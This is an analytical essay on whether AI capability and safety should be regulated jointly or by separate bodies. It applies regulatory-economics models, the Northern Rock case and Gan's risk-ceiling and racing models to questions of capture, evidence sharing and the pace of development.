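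Suppose a single investigator earns a prize whenever the limits change. Searching only for evidence to tighten them, or only for evidence to loosen them, gives a 60 percent chance of the prize. Searching for both costs twice as much and lowers the chance to 48 percent, because 36 percent of the time the investigator finds both pieces of evidence, which cancel out and leave the limits unchanged. The second search is therefore not worth making, however large the prize. Paying the investigator when the limits stay the same doesn't help, because the investigator could earn that payment by doing nothing. Offering different prizes for tightening and loosening doesn't help either.

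Now suppose the government hires two advocates and promises each one \$100,000 if the government moves in that advocate's direction. An advocate wins if their own search succeeds and their rival's fails, which has a chance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Each advocate's expected prize is therefore \$24,000, just enough to cover the cost of a search, so the government gets both searches for an expected \$48,000.

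In general, if a search costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$, each advocate needs a prize of $K/(x(1-x))$. A lone investigator never searches both sides when $x$ is above one half. When evidence is harder to find, a lone investigator can be worth hiring but is expensive. At $x = 0.3$, the investigator's prize must be at least \$200,000, for an expected cost of \$84,000, while two advocates still cost \$48,000 in total.

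Two advocates lose their advantage over one investigator if the government can pay for evidence directly. At \$40,000 per piece, one investigator would search both sides as willingly as two advocates. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, also allows payment for information but still finds that people who favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

A more serious difficulty for AI is that advocates may hide what they find. A safety agency that tests a model may discover that the model's safeguards work better than expected, but it gains nothing by reporting this. As Tirole notes, the status quo can then survive just because one side is concealing evidence and the other has found none. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds a similar trade-off with a single adviser. An adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker has more incentive to look for information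 but reveals less of it.

The timing of the advocates' searches also matters. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models two advocates whose evidence arrives in stages. Once one has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless rewarded for that outcome. But if the status quo is rewarded, both advocates can earn something without searching, so the government has to pay them more than their searches cost. It can save that money by having them search in turn, much as spending ministries make their case for a budget before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough, and with AI, the developer's next model may arrive during the delay.

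These models also have only one decision-maker. The advocates collect the evidence, and someone above them weighs it and chooses. Tirole assumes that this person chooses well. So the result supports having separate investigators, but a single body that sets both controls could employ them.

### Capture and divided knowledge

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Tirole traces it to the fact that officials know more about a firm than the legislature does, so they can do the firm a favour by keeping quiet. Outright bribery is not necessary, since the reward can be a later job or an easier working relationship. On this account, an interest group has the most influence where it gains from officials' silence, as a developer with a bad test result does.

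*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that a government can protect itself from collusion by dividing tasks and information among several regulators, even if none of them is especially honest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one regulator learns how dangerous a developer's model is and another learns how weak its safeguards are. Hiding the danger is worth \$10 million to the developer if the safeguards look sound, but only \$4 million if the other regulator has found them weak. An official who knew both facts could ask for \$10 million whenever silence was worth that much. An official who knows only about the danger can't ask for more than \$4 million and be sure the developer will accept. The government can then deter the bribe with a smaller reward for honesty or a milder penalty.

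Laffont and Martimort's argument depends on regulators making such safe offers. A corrupt official willing to risk a refusal might still ask for \$10 million. The regulators must also be unable to pool what they know, which directly conflicts with the case for joint control. In the earlier worked example, the prices set by two regulators who each ignored the other's work did more harm together than either would have done alone. Keeping regulators from sharing information makes them harder to capture, but it can also leave each without facts it needs.

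Dividing the work by time avoids some of this conflict. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) compare a single monitor who checks a risky firm before and after an accident with two monitors, an inspector who checks before and an investigator who checks after. Both check whether the firm took proper care. A single monitor can spread the firm's bribes over both periods, and they assume that several small bribes are easier to conceal than one large one. With two monitors, the firm risks having the investigator uncover both its carelessness and its deal with the inspector. Separation therefore makes capture harder and makes it worthwhile to investigate more accidents.

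An AI inspector and an accident investigator could share technical files freely after an incident, because the protection comes from the investigator's independence. But this arrangement does little against a catastrophe so large that nobody is able to investigate it afterward.

More officials can also mean more bribes. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Shleifer and Vishny in which each official demands a separate bribe and the total becomes excessive. They think this argument is more convincing where institutions are weak.

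### Who pays for AI evaluation, and who decides

Current proposals for separation in AI mostly aim to prevent capture. Under one popular scheme, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. These verifiers compete for business, which is supposed to keep their standards high and up to date. Several American states have taken up the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient.

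Having many verifiers does not protect against this. In Laffont and Martimort's setting, the firm has to deal with every regulator, whereas a developer shopping for a certificate only needs to find one accommodating verifier. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This is an improvement for losses an insurer can pay. But if a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, limited liability creates the same gamble for the insurer as it does for developers.

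In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to thirty days before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations in response to the proposal, compares industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

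One proposal would separate three functions from the start, structurally and financially. Only non-industry money would fund specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, so that different evaluators could compare their results. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would conduct the evaluations. The proposal's example pairs RAND, for its national security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its expertise in civil and political rights.

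This plan divides safety control into stages but doesn't assign control of capability to anyone, so it offers little evidence on whether one body should control safety and also cap capability. It does show that roles can be divided according to who pays. A developer can safely pay for a test bench under this plan because someone else decides what counts as passing. Developers would also commit funding and model access together for several years, whereas companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

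*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a much more concentrated arrangement, in which the US government brings the development of human-level AI into a single project under its control. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. Congress would empower a civilian board of technical experts to decide whether the project could train a large model at a new compute threshold or use finished models for particular kinds of internal research. Technical teams would have to show the board that each major step was safe, and a step would go ahead only if a supermajority agreed.

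As far as possible, the board would judge only technical safety. A separate geopolitics division and the wider policy establishment would decide how to use AI strategically and how to negotiate with rival states. The board would therefore have the narrow mandate that supporters of separation want, but it would also control capability, since it could stop a larger training run. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy, and that concern about a rival state could affect how much risk the board accepts.

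### Too few experts, and evidence they have to share

Each additional body needs people who can test advanced AI. Nguyen and colleagues call such talent the scarcest resource and note that it is increasingly concentrated in private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse finds the same shortage among possible board members. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and notes that few people understand both AI and auditing.

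The shortage can cancel the advantage of having two advocates. In the example above, a lone investigator who searched one side had a 60 percent chance of finding evidence. If the government splits its only good testing team in two and each half succeeds 30 percent of the time, two advocates will on average find no more evidence than that investigator did. They will at least search both sides, but the government may have to pay for two offices.

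Nguyen and colleagues hope to increase the supply of evaluators through conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a career in itself and scholarships in return for public service. In the meantime, they would let developers lend staff to build the shared evaluation tools. This seems a sensible compromise, although it relies on company engineers to build the tools that will be used to evaluate their own companies' models.

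Separate bodies also need to see much of the same evidence, and copying it is risky. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. A second body with the same access would presumably be another. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. An agency could then act on a result without holding all the evidence behind it. But a capability regulator may not be able to learn from a public rating why a safeguard failed, and it would need to know that to decide whether a larger model would defeat the safeguard too.

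Hastings-Woodhouse faces this trade-off when she separates the people who estimate risk from those who manage it. Estimating a risk is descriptive, but managing it involves value judgements, which can distort the estimate if the two tasks are mixed. In 1983 the National Research Council, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals, agreed that the tasks were different but did not recommend separate staff, because it feared that they would communicate less. Given the stakes, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate staff anyway, and suggests measures such as weekly meetings to keep them sharing information. Sharing information is easier inside one project than between two public agencies with different legal powers over secrets.

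### A body that can only refuse

Supporters of joint control reasonably reply that a safety body with no responsibility for progress will refuse too much. An accident that follows an approval is much easier to notice than the medicine or software that a refusal prevented. A safety office can therefore neglect benefits for the same reason that a joint office neglects safety, which is that they are hard to measure.

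Tirole studied a version of this problem in which a finance ministry oversees a public enterprise. The enterprise starts an investment, the first stage costs more than expected, and the government must decide whether to pay $J$ to finish it. If finishing would bring a total benefit of $A$, a government that counts all of it finishes whenever $A > J$, because the money already spent is gone. The enterprise knows this, so it has little reason to control its costs. It would try harder if an overrun handed the decision to a finance ministry that counts only the monetary share $a$ of the benefit and finishes only when $aA > J$. But this ministry may be tougher than discipline requires, in which case Tirole would make it give some weight to consumer prices as well.

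A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a finished model would bring benefits of 10, including 5 to its developer. It would cause harm of 8 without safeguards and 2 with them. Safeguards cost the developer 1 and must be added during training.

A joint body approves a finished model without safeguards because its benefit of 10 exceeds its harm of 8. The developer expects this and avoids spending money on safeguards, so society gains 2 when it could have gained 7. A safety body that counts only harm refuses the model with or without safeguards, so the developer again has no reason to install them, and society gains nothing.

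If the safety body counts a fraction $w$ of the benefit, it approves a model when $10w$ exceeds the harm. For any $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8, it approves the model with safeguards and refuses the one without. The developer therefore pays 1 for safeguards to earn 5, and society gets the full 7. The safety body's threat to refuse the model without safeguards is credible because it still undervalues the benefit.

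The threat disappears if someone can overrule the body. Tirole notes that a prime minister who routinely took over such decisions and balanced all the goals would recreate the single decision-maker. A safety body would therefore need protection from whoever wants the model released. Martimort (1999) concludes in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* that having two regulators produces a less efficient outcome at first but makes a bargain harder to reopen later, which helps a government that has trouble keeping its word.

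The answer also assumes that a developer with a reason to install adequate safeguards can do so. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before convincing safety cases for them are possible, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. In that case, refusing a model cannot improve the developer's behaviour, and is worthwhile only if the model would do more harm than good. A body with a low $w$ may then refuse models worth having, while one with a high $w$ may stop threatening to refuse developers who could have done better. Whoever writes the mandate has to choose $w$ without knowing which kind of developer the body will meet.

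## The case for separate bodies bound by shared rules

A legislature can leave capability and safety with different bodies and still link their decisions by fixing in advance how a decision by one changes what the other may do. Each body keeps its own mandate, staff and record. Supporters hope this will keep each body's officials focused on one goal without the mutual ignorance that did so much damage in the worked example.

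The drafters still have to consider both controls together when they write the rule. If they get the connection between them wrong, both bodies will keep applying the mistake until the legislature changes the law.

### Four ways to tie two bodies together

A **conditional rule**, such as Amodei's proposed law, permits an increase in capability only if stated safeguards are in place. Developers' own threshold policies have the same form. With two bodies, a capability agency could define the thresholds and test which ones a model has passed, and a safety agency could certify the safeguards for each level.

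Such a rule gives the developer a reason to put effort into safety. In the worked example, suppose the law allowed 6 units of capability plus half a unit for each unit of safety effort. Even with no safety requirement, the developer would choose about 1.9 units of safety effort, because that would let it have 7 units of capability. Welfare would be about 22.4, compared with 18 under a plain cap and 24 under the best joint policy. But the drafters could pick the right exchange rate only if they knew how the two controls interact, and for real AI systems they would have to guess.

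A duty to consult is weaker. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult government wildlife biologists before it builds or licenses something that may harm a protected species. The biologists write an opinion, and the agency then makes its own decision, though it risks losing in court if it ignores them. Similarly, an AI capability agency could be required to consult the safety agency before raising a compute cap. Consultation helps if the agencies lack information, but much less if they want different things.

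A veto lets the second body block the decision. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for filling wetlands, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can forbid the use of a site. The EPA has done so fewer than twenty times since 1972, so a veto need not bring decisions to a halt.

Vetoes do make refusals more common. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each wrongly approve 10 percent of dangerous AI models and wrongly refuse 10 percent of safe ones. If both must approve a model and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous models get through, but 19 percent of safe ones are refused. If both agencies rely on the same flawed test, they will mostly make the same mistakes, and the second approval adds little.

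Finally, the law can set the order of decisions. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on the concentration of certain pollutants, and the states then write plans to meet them. For AI, one body could set a compute cap for the coming year, and a safety agency would then write requirements for the models that developers can train under it. The safety agency would no longer have to guess the cap, though the body setting it would still have to guess how good the safeguards will be.

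### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Two bodies may also make promises that nobody can keep together. Gan's paper on risk ceilings and development deadlines shows how this could happen. It compares six rules for pacing a developer:

| Rule | What the developer must do | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for customers | Stop capability and safety research and use all compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
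| Pause with safety research | Stop dedicated capability research and move its compute to safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute does safety work |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and for safety research | How the developer classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety, leaving capability research alone | The same as for compute floors |
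| Research-model lag | Use only models of a certain age for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a cap | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

Every rule except the ceiling controls how the developer uses its compute and models. Capability therefore arrives on the same dates whether safety research succeeds or fails, and only the risk changes. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, compute floors that delayed development by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models it had not learned to control. A lag would raise the probability by 16.8 points.

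A ceiling fixes the risk and lets the dates change. Gan writes the monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in the coming month when that chance is small, as

$$\lambda = (h + kv)\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the danger of running the current model, $v$ is the speed at which capability grows, and $k$ is the danger that each unit of new capability adds. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. To stay at a ceiling $c$, the developer slows to

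$$v = \frac{c\,e^{S} - h}{k}.$$

As the freed compute adds to $S$, the developer can speed up again. If $he^{-S}$ alone is above $c$, the existing model is already too dangerous to run, and the developer exceeds the ceiling even if it stops completely.

At full speed, Gan's scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The ceiling limits the hazard across three companies to 0.049 a month, which full-speed development would exceed after about 13 months. The deadline allows each capability milestone to arrive at most 12 months late, about as long as a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

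Whether a regulator can promise both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. So $S$ has to reach $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$. With all compute in safety research, the developer adds 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Let $a$ be the true productivity as a fraction of that figure. The developer has at most $18 + 12 = 30$ months, so it needs

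$$0.236\,a \times 30 \ge 4.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \ge 0.57.$$

Below 0.57, no plan can keep both promises. Even this is generous, since the calculation leaves no compute for building the model.

Gan also finds a plan that works whenever $a$ is at least 0.69. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Gan's results leave the question open for values of $a$ between 0.57 and 0.69.

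Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. At $a = 0.69$, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a milder plan reduces customers' loss to 4.1 percent. All these figures depend on judgments about risk that Gan does not claim to have estimated. They also depend on knowledge from early models continuing to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

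### When different bodies make the two promises

Gan's model has a single regulator, who can check that the two promises are compatible before making them. Suppose instead that a safety agency promises the ceiling and a security ministry promises the deadline. If each ignored the other's promise, the ministry could meet the deadline by letting developers run at full speed, and the agency could stay under the ceiling by making them wait for as long as safety research takes. Neither would discover a problem by checking only its own plan.

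If safety research then turns out half as productive as the fitted value, a developer that slows down to obey the ceiling falls 25 months behind. At a quarter of the fitted value, it falls 52 months behind. After a year, the ministry would order it to speed up, and the safety agency would forbid it. By Gan's inequality, keeping both promises at half productivity would require the safety agency to raise the ceiling it is responsible for to at least 0.082 a month, or the ministry to extend its own deadline to at least 16.4 months.

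Where both promises are feasible, the bodies must also agree on when to use the delay. Gan's plan uses the whole year at the start, when the models are still fairly safe. A month of pausing with the usual amount of safety research becomes less valuable as development goes on. After about 16 months it adds to the risk, because the existing model is dangerous to keep running and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A ministry worried about rivals might still prefer to save the year until the danger becomes obvious.

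The ministry's instinct to wait is sometimes right. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start a one-year pause is a little after month 9. Even then, waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by only about three percentage points compared with pausing at once.

A third body could block Gan's plan without changing either promise. An agency that enforced the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers would make the plan illegal, because it succeeds at low productivity by giving customers nothing until development ends.

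A legislature could prevent much of this by stating what evidence both promises depend on, and which promise takes priority if that evidence is missing. The safety agency would probably have the best estimate of how productive safety research is, and would have to share that estimate with the ministry. But the agency would also have an incentive to be pessimistic, because a low estimate justifies more delay, so the ministry would want someone else to check the figure.

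The safety agency could also keep its promise and still allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is the total risk if the hazard stays at the ceiling for all 30 months. The simulated plans carry far less risk because their hazard is well below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on total risk would be a better promise, although it would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

### How a later cap can distort an earlier rule

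Regulators can undermine each other even when both want the best for society and know all the costs. *Policy spillovers in the regulation of multiple pollutants* (Ambec and Coria 2017, the working-paper version of their 2018 article) studies countries that regulate a local air pollutant while expecting an international body to cap their carbon emissions later. The international body wants to meet a global target cheaply, so it gives looser caps to countries where cutting carbon costs more. A country can therefore get a looser cap by making its own carbon cuts more expensive.

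Whether the country regulates local pollution too strictly or too loosely depends on the technology. It regulates too strictly if cleaning the local air makes carbon cuts more expensive, as with power-station scrubbers (diseconomies of scope), and too loosely if cleaning the air makes them cheaper (economies of scope).

The cost function is the one from Ambec and Coria's earlier work, without the part that only the firm knows. One more unit of local clean-up changes the country's later carbon obligation by $-\omega/m$. The error in local clean-up is

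$$\bar q_1 - q_1^* = \frac{\omega k}{mb + m^2 - \omega^2},$$

where $k$ is the cost of the last unit of carbon reduction under the best policy, and $b$ is how fast the benefit of local clean-up falls. Take $m = b = 1$ and $k = 5$, and let the first unit of local clean-up be worth 10. With diseconomies of $\omega = 0.5$, the country should do 4.3 units. With economies of the same size, $\omega = -0.5$, it should do 7.1. It does 5.7 in both cases.

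A carbon tax removes the temptation. The country's firm cuts carbon until cutting the last tonne costs as much as the tax on it. If a stricter local rule leads the firm to cut one tonne less, the country saves the cost of that cut but pays the same amount in tax, so it gains nothing. This works only if the international body returns the revenue by a formula that ignores each country's emissions, such as equal shares. If the country kept its own revenue, the tax would only move money from its firms to its treasury, and the temptation would return.

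In the model, the distortion disappears if the international body sets its caps first or if both regulators decide at the same time. But if the international body's mandate leaves out local pollution, it picks the wrong cap even when it moves first. Caps that ignore costs, such as an equal cut per person, would also stop the manipulation, but they would make the global target more expensive to meet.

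National AI safety agencies could face the same temptation if they expected an international capability limit to be looser for countries that would lose more by slowing down. In the worked example, safety work reduces what a country loses by giving up capability, so a country would require too little of it before the negotiations in order to look as if it would still lose a lot by slowing down. If safety research raised capability by more than it displaced, the country would require too much. Negotiators could avoid both errors by agreeing on the capability limit first, or by taxing compute and returning the money in equal shares.

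The effect may be smaller for AI than for pollution because frontier developers are concentrated in a few large countries. Ambec and Coria mostly assume many small countries. In an extension, a large country distorts its local rules less under caps because it takes into account part of the benefit that its own carbon cuts bring to the world. The model also leaves out how safeguards reduce the harm from capability, which could change the size of the error or even its direction.

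A shared rule can also be too uniform. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (Adler, Andreana and de Jong, 2026) models regulators that charge airlines for emissions. When regions are alike, one uniform global charge works better than separate regional regulators, which charge too much in total. But separate regulators can do better if the regions differ enough. In their simulation of flights within and between North America and Western Europe, the best arrangement is one global regulator that sets a different charge for each region. However, North America would be worse off than under separate regulators, and keeping it in the agreement would require payments of €7 billion to €10 billion a year.

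### What cooperation is worth in finance

Central banks and financial authorities are closer to the AI case than the airline regulators are, because they divide tasks within one economy rather than territory. In *Tight Money-Tight Credit*, Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) model a central bank that raises interest rates when inflation rises, and a financial authority that subsidizes lenders when credit spreads widen. A credit spread is the extra return that lending to risky businesses has to earn. Each tool affects both targets, because a lower interest rate also narrows spreads, and a subsidy to lenders raises inflation by increasing investment.

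The model economy is fit to American data and subject to shocks that make business projects riskier. The loss in the table is the share of consumption that households would give up to avoid these shocks. It comes from slides that Carrillo and colleagues presented in 2017. The figure for two authorities that don't cooperate is the best result plus the 0.30 points they report.

| Arrangement | Loss, percent of consumption |
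|---|---|
| Interest rate responds to inflation only | 6.49 |
| Interest rate responds to inflation and credit spreads | 5.23 |
| Two authorities with different aims, not cooperating | 4.15 |
| Two separate rules, set to maximise welfare | 3.85 |

In the 2017 working paper, Carrillo and colleagues report that two rules beat the simple rule by 264 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the single augmented rule by 138. The 2019 version puts the loss from non-cooperation at 30 basis points, so adding the second instrument gains more than four times as much as having the two authorities cooperate. Two authorities that ignore each other's aims still do much better than a central bank that tries to handle both problems with the interest rate.

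The loss of 30 basis points comes from the authorities' different aims. The central bank wants stable inflation and a stable interest rate, while the financial authority wants stable spreads and a stable subsidy. Left alone, the central bank responds much too strongly to inflation, and the financial authority responds too weakly to spreads. If both authorities maximise welfare, the loss disappears even though they still decide separately. Cooperation with the wrong weights leaves a small loss, and the best compromise gives 77 percent of the weight to the financial authority's aims.

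Other economists disagree about how much cooperation helps. In the literature that Carrillo and colleagues review in an earlier draft, Angelini, Neri and Panetta find that coordination makes little difference, while Bodenstein, Guerrieri and LaBriola find that it can matter a good deal. De Paoli and Paustian find negligible gains when the authorities can commit to their policies in advance, and larger gains for some shocks when they cannot. Their result gives some support to binding separate AI regulators by rules, since a rule fixed in advance may provide most of the benefits of cooperation.

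These models describe ordinary economic ups and downs. Carrillo and colleagues warn in their slides that their method misses the dynamics of a crisis, and that their financial policy does nothing to prevent one. With AI, most people worry mainly about a crisis. Britain's experience in 2007 gives some idea of how separate authorities behave in a crisis.

### Northern Rock and the question of who was in charge

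In 1997 the British government decided to move banking supervision from the Bank of England to a new body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). After the move, the FSA supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the stability of the financial system, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money. A written memorandum set out these roles, and officials from all three met regularly in a standing committee, so Britain in effect had separate bodies with a duty to consult.

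Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised most of its money from financial markets rather than from savers. Those markets froze in August 2007. The Financial Services Authority told the Bank of England and the Treasury about the lender's trouble within days, and the three authorities spent the next month looking for a solution, including a takeover by another bank. On 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches the next morning, and the run ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee their deposits.

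The House of Commons Treasury Committee investigated and published its report, *The run on the Rock*, in January 2008. The report blamed the FSA for failing to supervise Northern Rock properly, and all three authorities for not preparing a deposit guarantee in advance. It found that the arrangement lacked clear leadership, but advised against dismantling it and recommended giving a deputy governor of the Bank of England clear responsibility for financial stability. In 2009 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee criticized the arrangement more harshly, concluding that the three authorities' roles were poorly defined and that it was unclear who was in charge.

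Separation was only partly to blame. The FSA failed at its own job of supervision, and a single authority could have supervised just as badly. The authorities also knew about the problem a month before the run, but no one had both the duty to prepare for the worst and the power to make the others act.

In April 2013 Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority and divided its work between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, took over the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. A Financial Policy Committee at the Bank monitors the system as a whole and can give both regulators binding directions on certain matters. The reform brought oversight of individual banks' safety and of the system's stability closer together, but gave the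 treatment of customers to a separate regulator.

The law now defines the relationship between these bodies in much more detail. The two regulators must coordinate. The Prudential Regulation Authority can veto an action by the Financial Conduct Authority that threatens financial stability or might cause a bank to fail in a damaging way. If a rescue may need public money, the Bank must notify the Treasury, and the Chancellor can then direct the Bank.

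In March 2023 the authorities sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend, with no public money and no loss to depositors. The sale is at least consistent with the reform having worked. But the bank was small and had a willing buyer, so this was a much easier test than a large bank failing in a general panic. Carrillo and colleagues also note in their draft that authorities can work against each other even inside one institution. Their example is Britain, where separate committees at the Bank of England handle monetary and financial policy.

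### Shared evidence and the last word

How well separate AI bodies could manage with shared rules depends mostly on whether they see the same evidence and who decides when they disagree. In the Northern Rock case, the authorities shared the bad news in time, but nobody took charge of the response. In the worked example, the regulators who could not see each other's decisions would have done badly even with a chairman, because the chairman would have been working from two incompatible plans.

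One way to test a proposed AI law is to put a difficult case to its drafters. For example, if safety research proved half as productive as expected while the rival country was eight months behind, the drafters should be able to say who would receive the new estimate, how soon the other body would see it, and whether the ceiling or the deadline would change. It is not enough to answer that the two agencies will consult, because Britain relied on consultation between agencies in 2007 and it worked poorly.

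The shared rules should also specify what the developer does while the agencies argue. In Gan's scenario, a month-long dispute near the beginning matters little whether or not development continues, since the hazard at full speed is below 0.5 percent a month. At the end, continuing at full speed for another month would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Stopping development then would still leave about a 45 percent chance, because half the hazard comes from models that already exist. The order to stop would have to take effect automatically months earlier, when the hazard first reached the ceiling, and only a named official should be able to lift it.

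## Do safety rules work if the pace of development is left free?

A safety regulator would need no power over speed if developers kept the same pace when safety rules tightened, but they might speed up. Better safeguards make extra speed less dangerous, while the reward for beating a rival to the next model stays the same. A developer that was holding back partly out of caution then has less reason to do so, and its extra speed undoes some of the rule's benefit.

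How much a safety rule helps depends on how much developers speed up in response. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent if developers kept the same pace. If they speed up and the risk ends up at 25 percent, the rule has lost a quarter of its benefit but is still well worth having. If the risk ends up at 45 percent, the rule has made catastrophe more likely.

A safety rule can also fall short without provoking an offsetting response, because it leaves developers moving as fast as before. The two problems are easy to confuse, but in Gan's racing model the unchanged pace is a much bigger problem than the offsetting response.

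### Racing when everyone shares the danger

Gan's racing model uses the same 18-month scenario as the paper on risk ceilings, with three competing developers. Each chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. If no catastrophe ruins them all, each company ends up with a business worth $B$, and one also wins commercial leadership, worth $3B$. A company that arrives a year ahead of two rivals who arrive together wins leadership 55 percent of the time, versus a third if all three arrive together.

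If one company arrives a month earlier, its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $0.05B$. This adds 2.5 percent to its expected payoff, which was $2B$ (the business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize). Getting its money a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent.

Against this gain of 2.75 percent, the company weighs the danger that its speed adds. Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. Let $V$ be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if all three companies took a month longer. One company's speed accounts for only a third of $V$, so it stops speeding up where

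$$\frac{V}{3} = 0.25\% + 2.5\%, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V \approx 8.3\%.$$

With $N$ companies, the condition is $V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$, where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half), and $\kappa$ is how much a month's lead improves the odds (0.075).

A body that set one pace for all three companies would count all of $V$ and ignore the prize, since one of the companies wins it at any pace. It would keep slowing the industry until another month of delay avoided only 0.25 percent. A racing developer therefore wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as this body does.

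| What sets the pace | Compute in capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three race, each counting all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Three race, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common pace | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One common pace, at most 12 months late | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

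A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, so the 69-month row is best read as an upper limit on what pacing could achieve. If a rival country can catch up within a year, the row with the 12-month cap is more relevant, and a common pace achieves much less. The third row shows roughly what would happen under perfect liability among the companies. Such liability would help a great deal, but the companies would still compete for the prize and so go faster than if they set their pace together.

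Like Gan's other results, these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common pace lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, and works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If the other inputs are right, the model shows that impatience and the danger developers ignore would not be enough to make them race this fast. Because of that assumption, though, it can't show that they race because of the prize.

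### How much of a safety rule the race gives back

Gan then raises every company's safety share and lets each choose its research share again. The table compares the result with the outcome if research had stayed at 50 percent. Gan doesn't report that second outcome, but it follows from the model's equations.

| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk at the common pace |
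|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4% |

The 25 percent rule would cut the risk by 29 points if the pace of development didn't change, but it cuts it by only 21 because the companies race harder, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Gan finds a similar effect when safety research becomes more productive and its share of compute stays the same, with faster racing cancelling between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

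In this model, a safety regulator with no power over speed achieves most of its aims. The danger that remains comes mainly from the race that was already under way.

The last column makes safety rules look worse than they should, because the common pace has no limit on delay. If nobody can delay development by more than 12 months, slowing all three companies by that much with the usual 5 percent safety share leaves a 47 percent risk. A 25 percent safety share in a free race leaves 54 percent. Gan doesn't report the result of combining the two, but the equations give a risk of about 16 percent, with customers getting two thirds of the compute. This is a strong argument for having both controls, although two separate bodies could produce the same result by each setting one.

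The jump to 75 percent research also calls for some caution. With the other 25 percent going to safety, nothing is left for customers. The companies can abandon their customers because the model counts only what they have at the end of the race, not the revenue they earn along the way. Real developers need that revenue to pay for chips, so the row for a 10 percent safety share, where customers still get 31 percent, is probably a better guide to how they might behave.

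If the law guaranteed customers their original 45 percent, a developer with a 25 percent safety share could put no more than 30 percent into research. Gan's equations then give about 21 months and a 36 percent risk. But a minimum for customers is a capability control, because it limits the pace of development.

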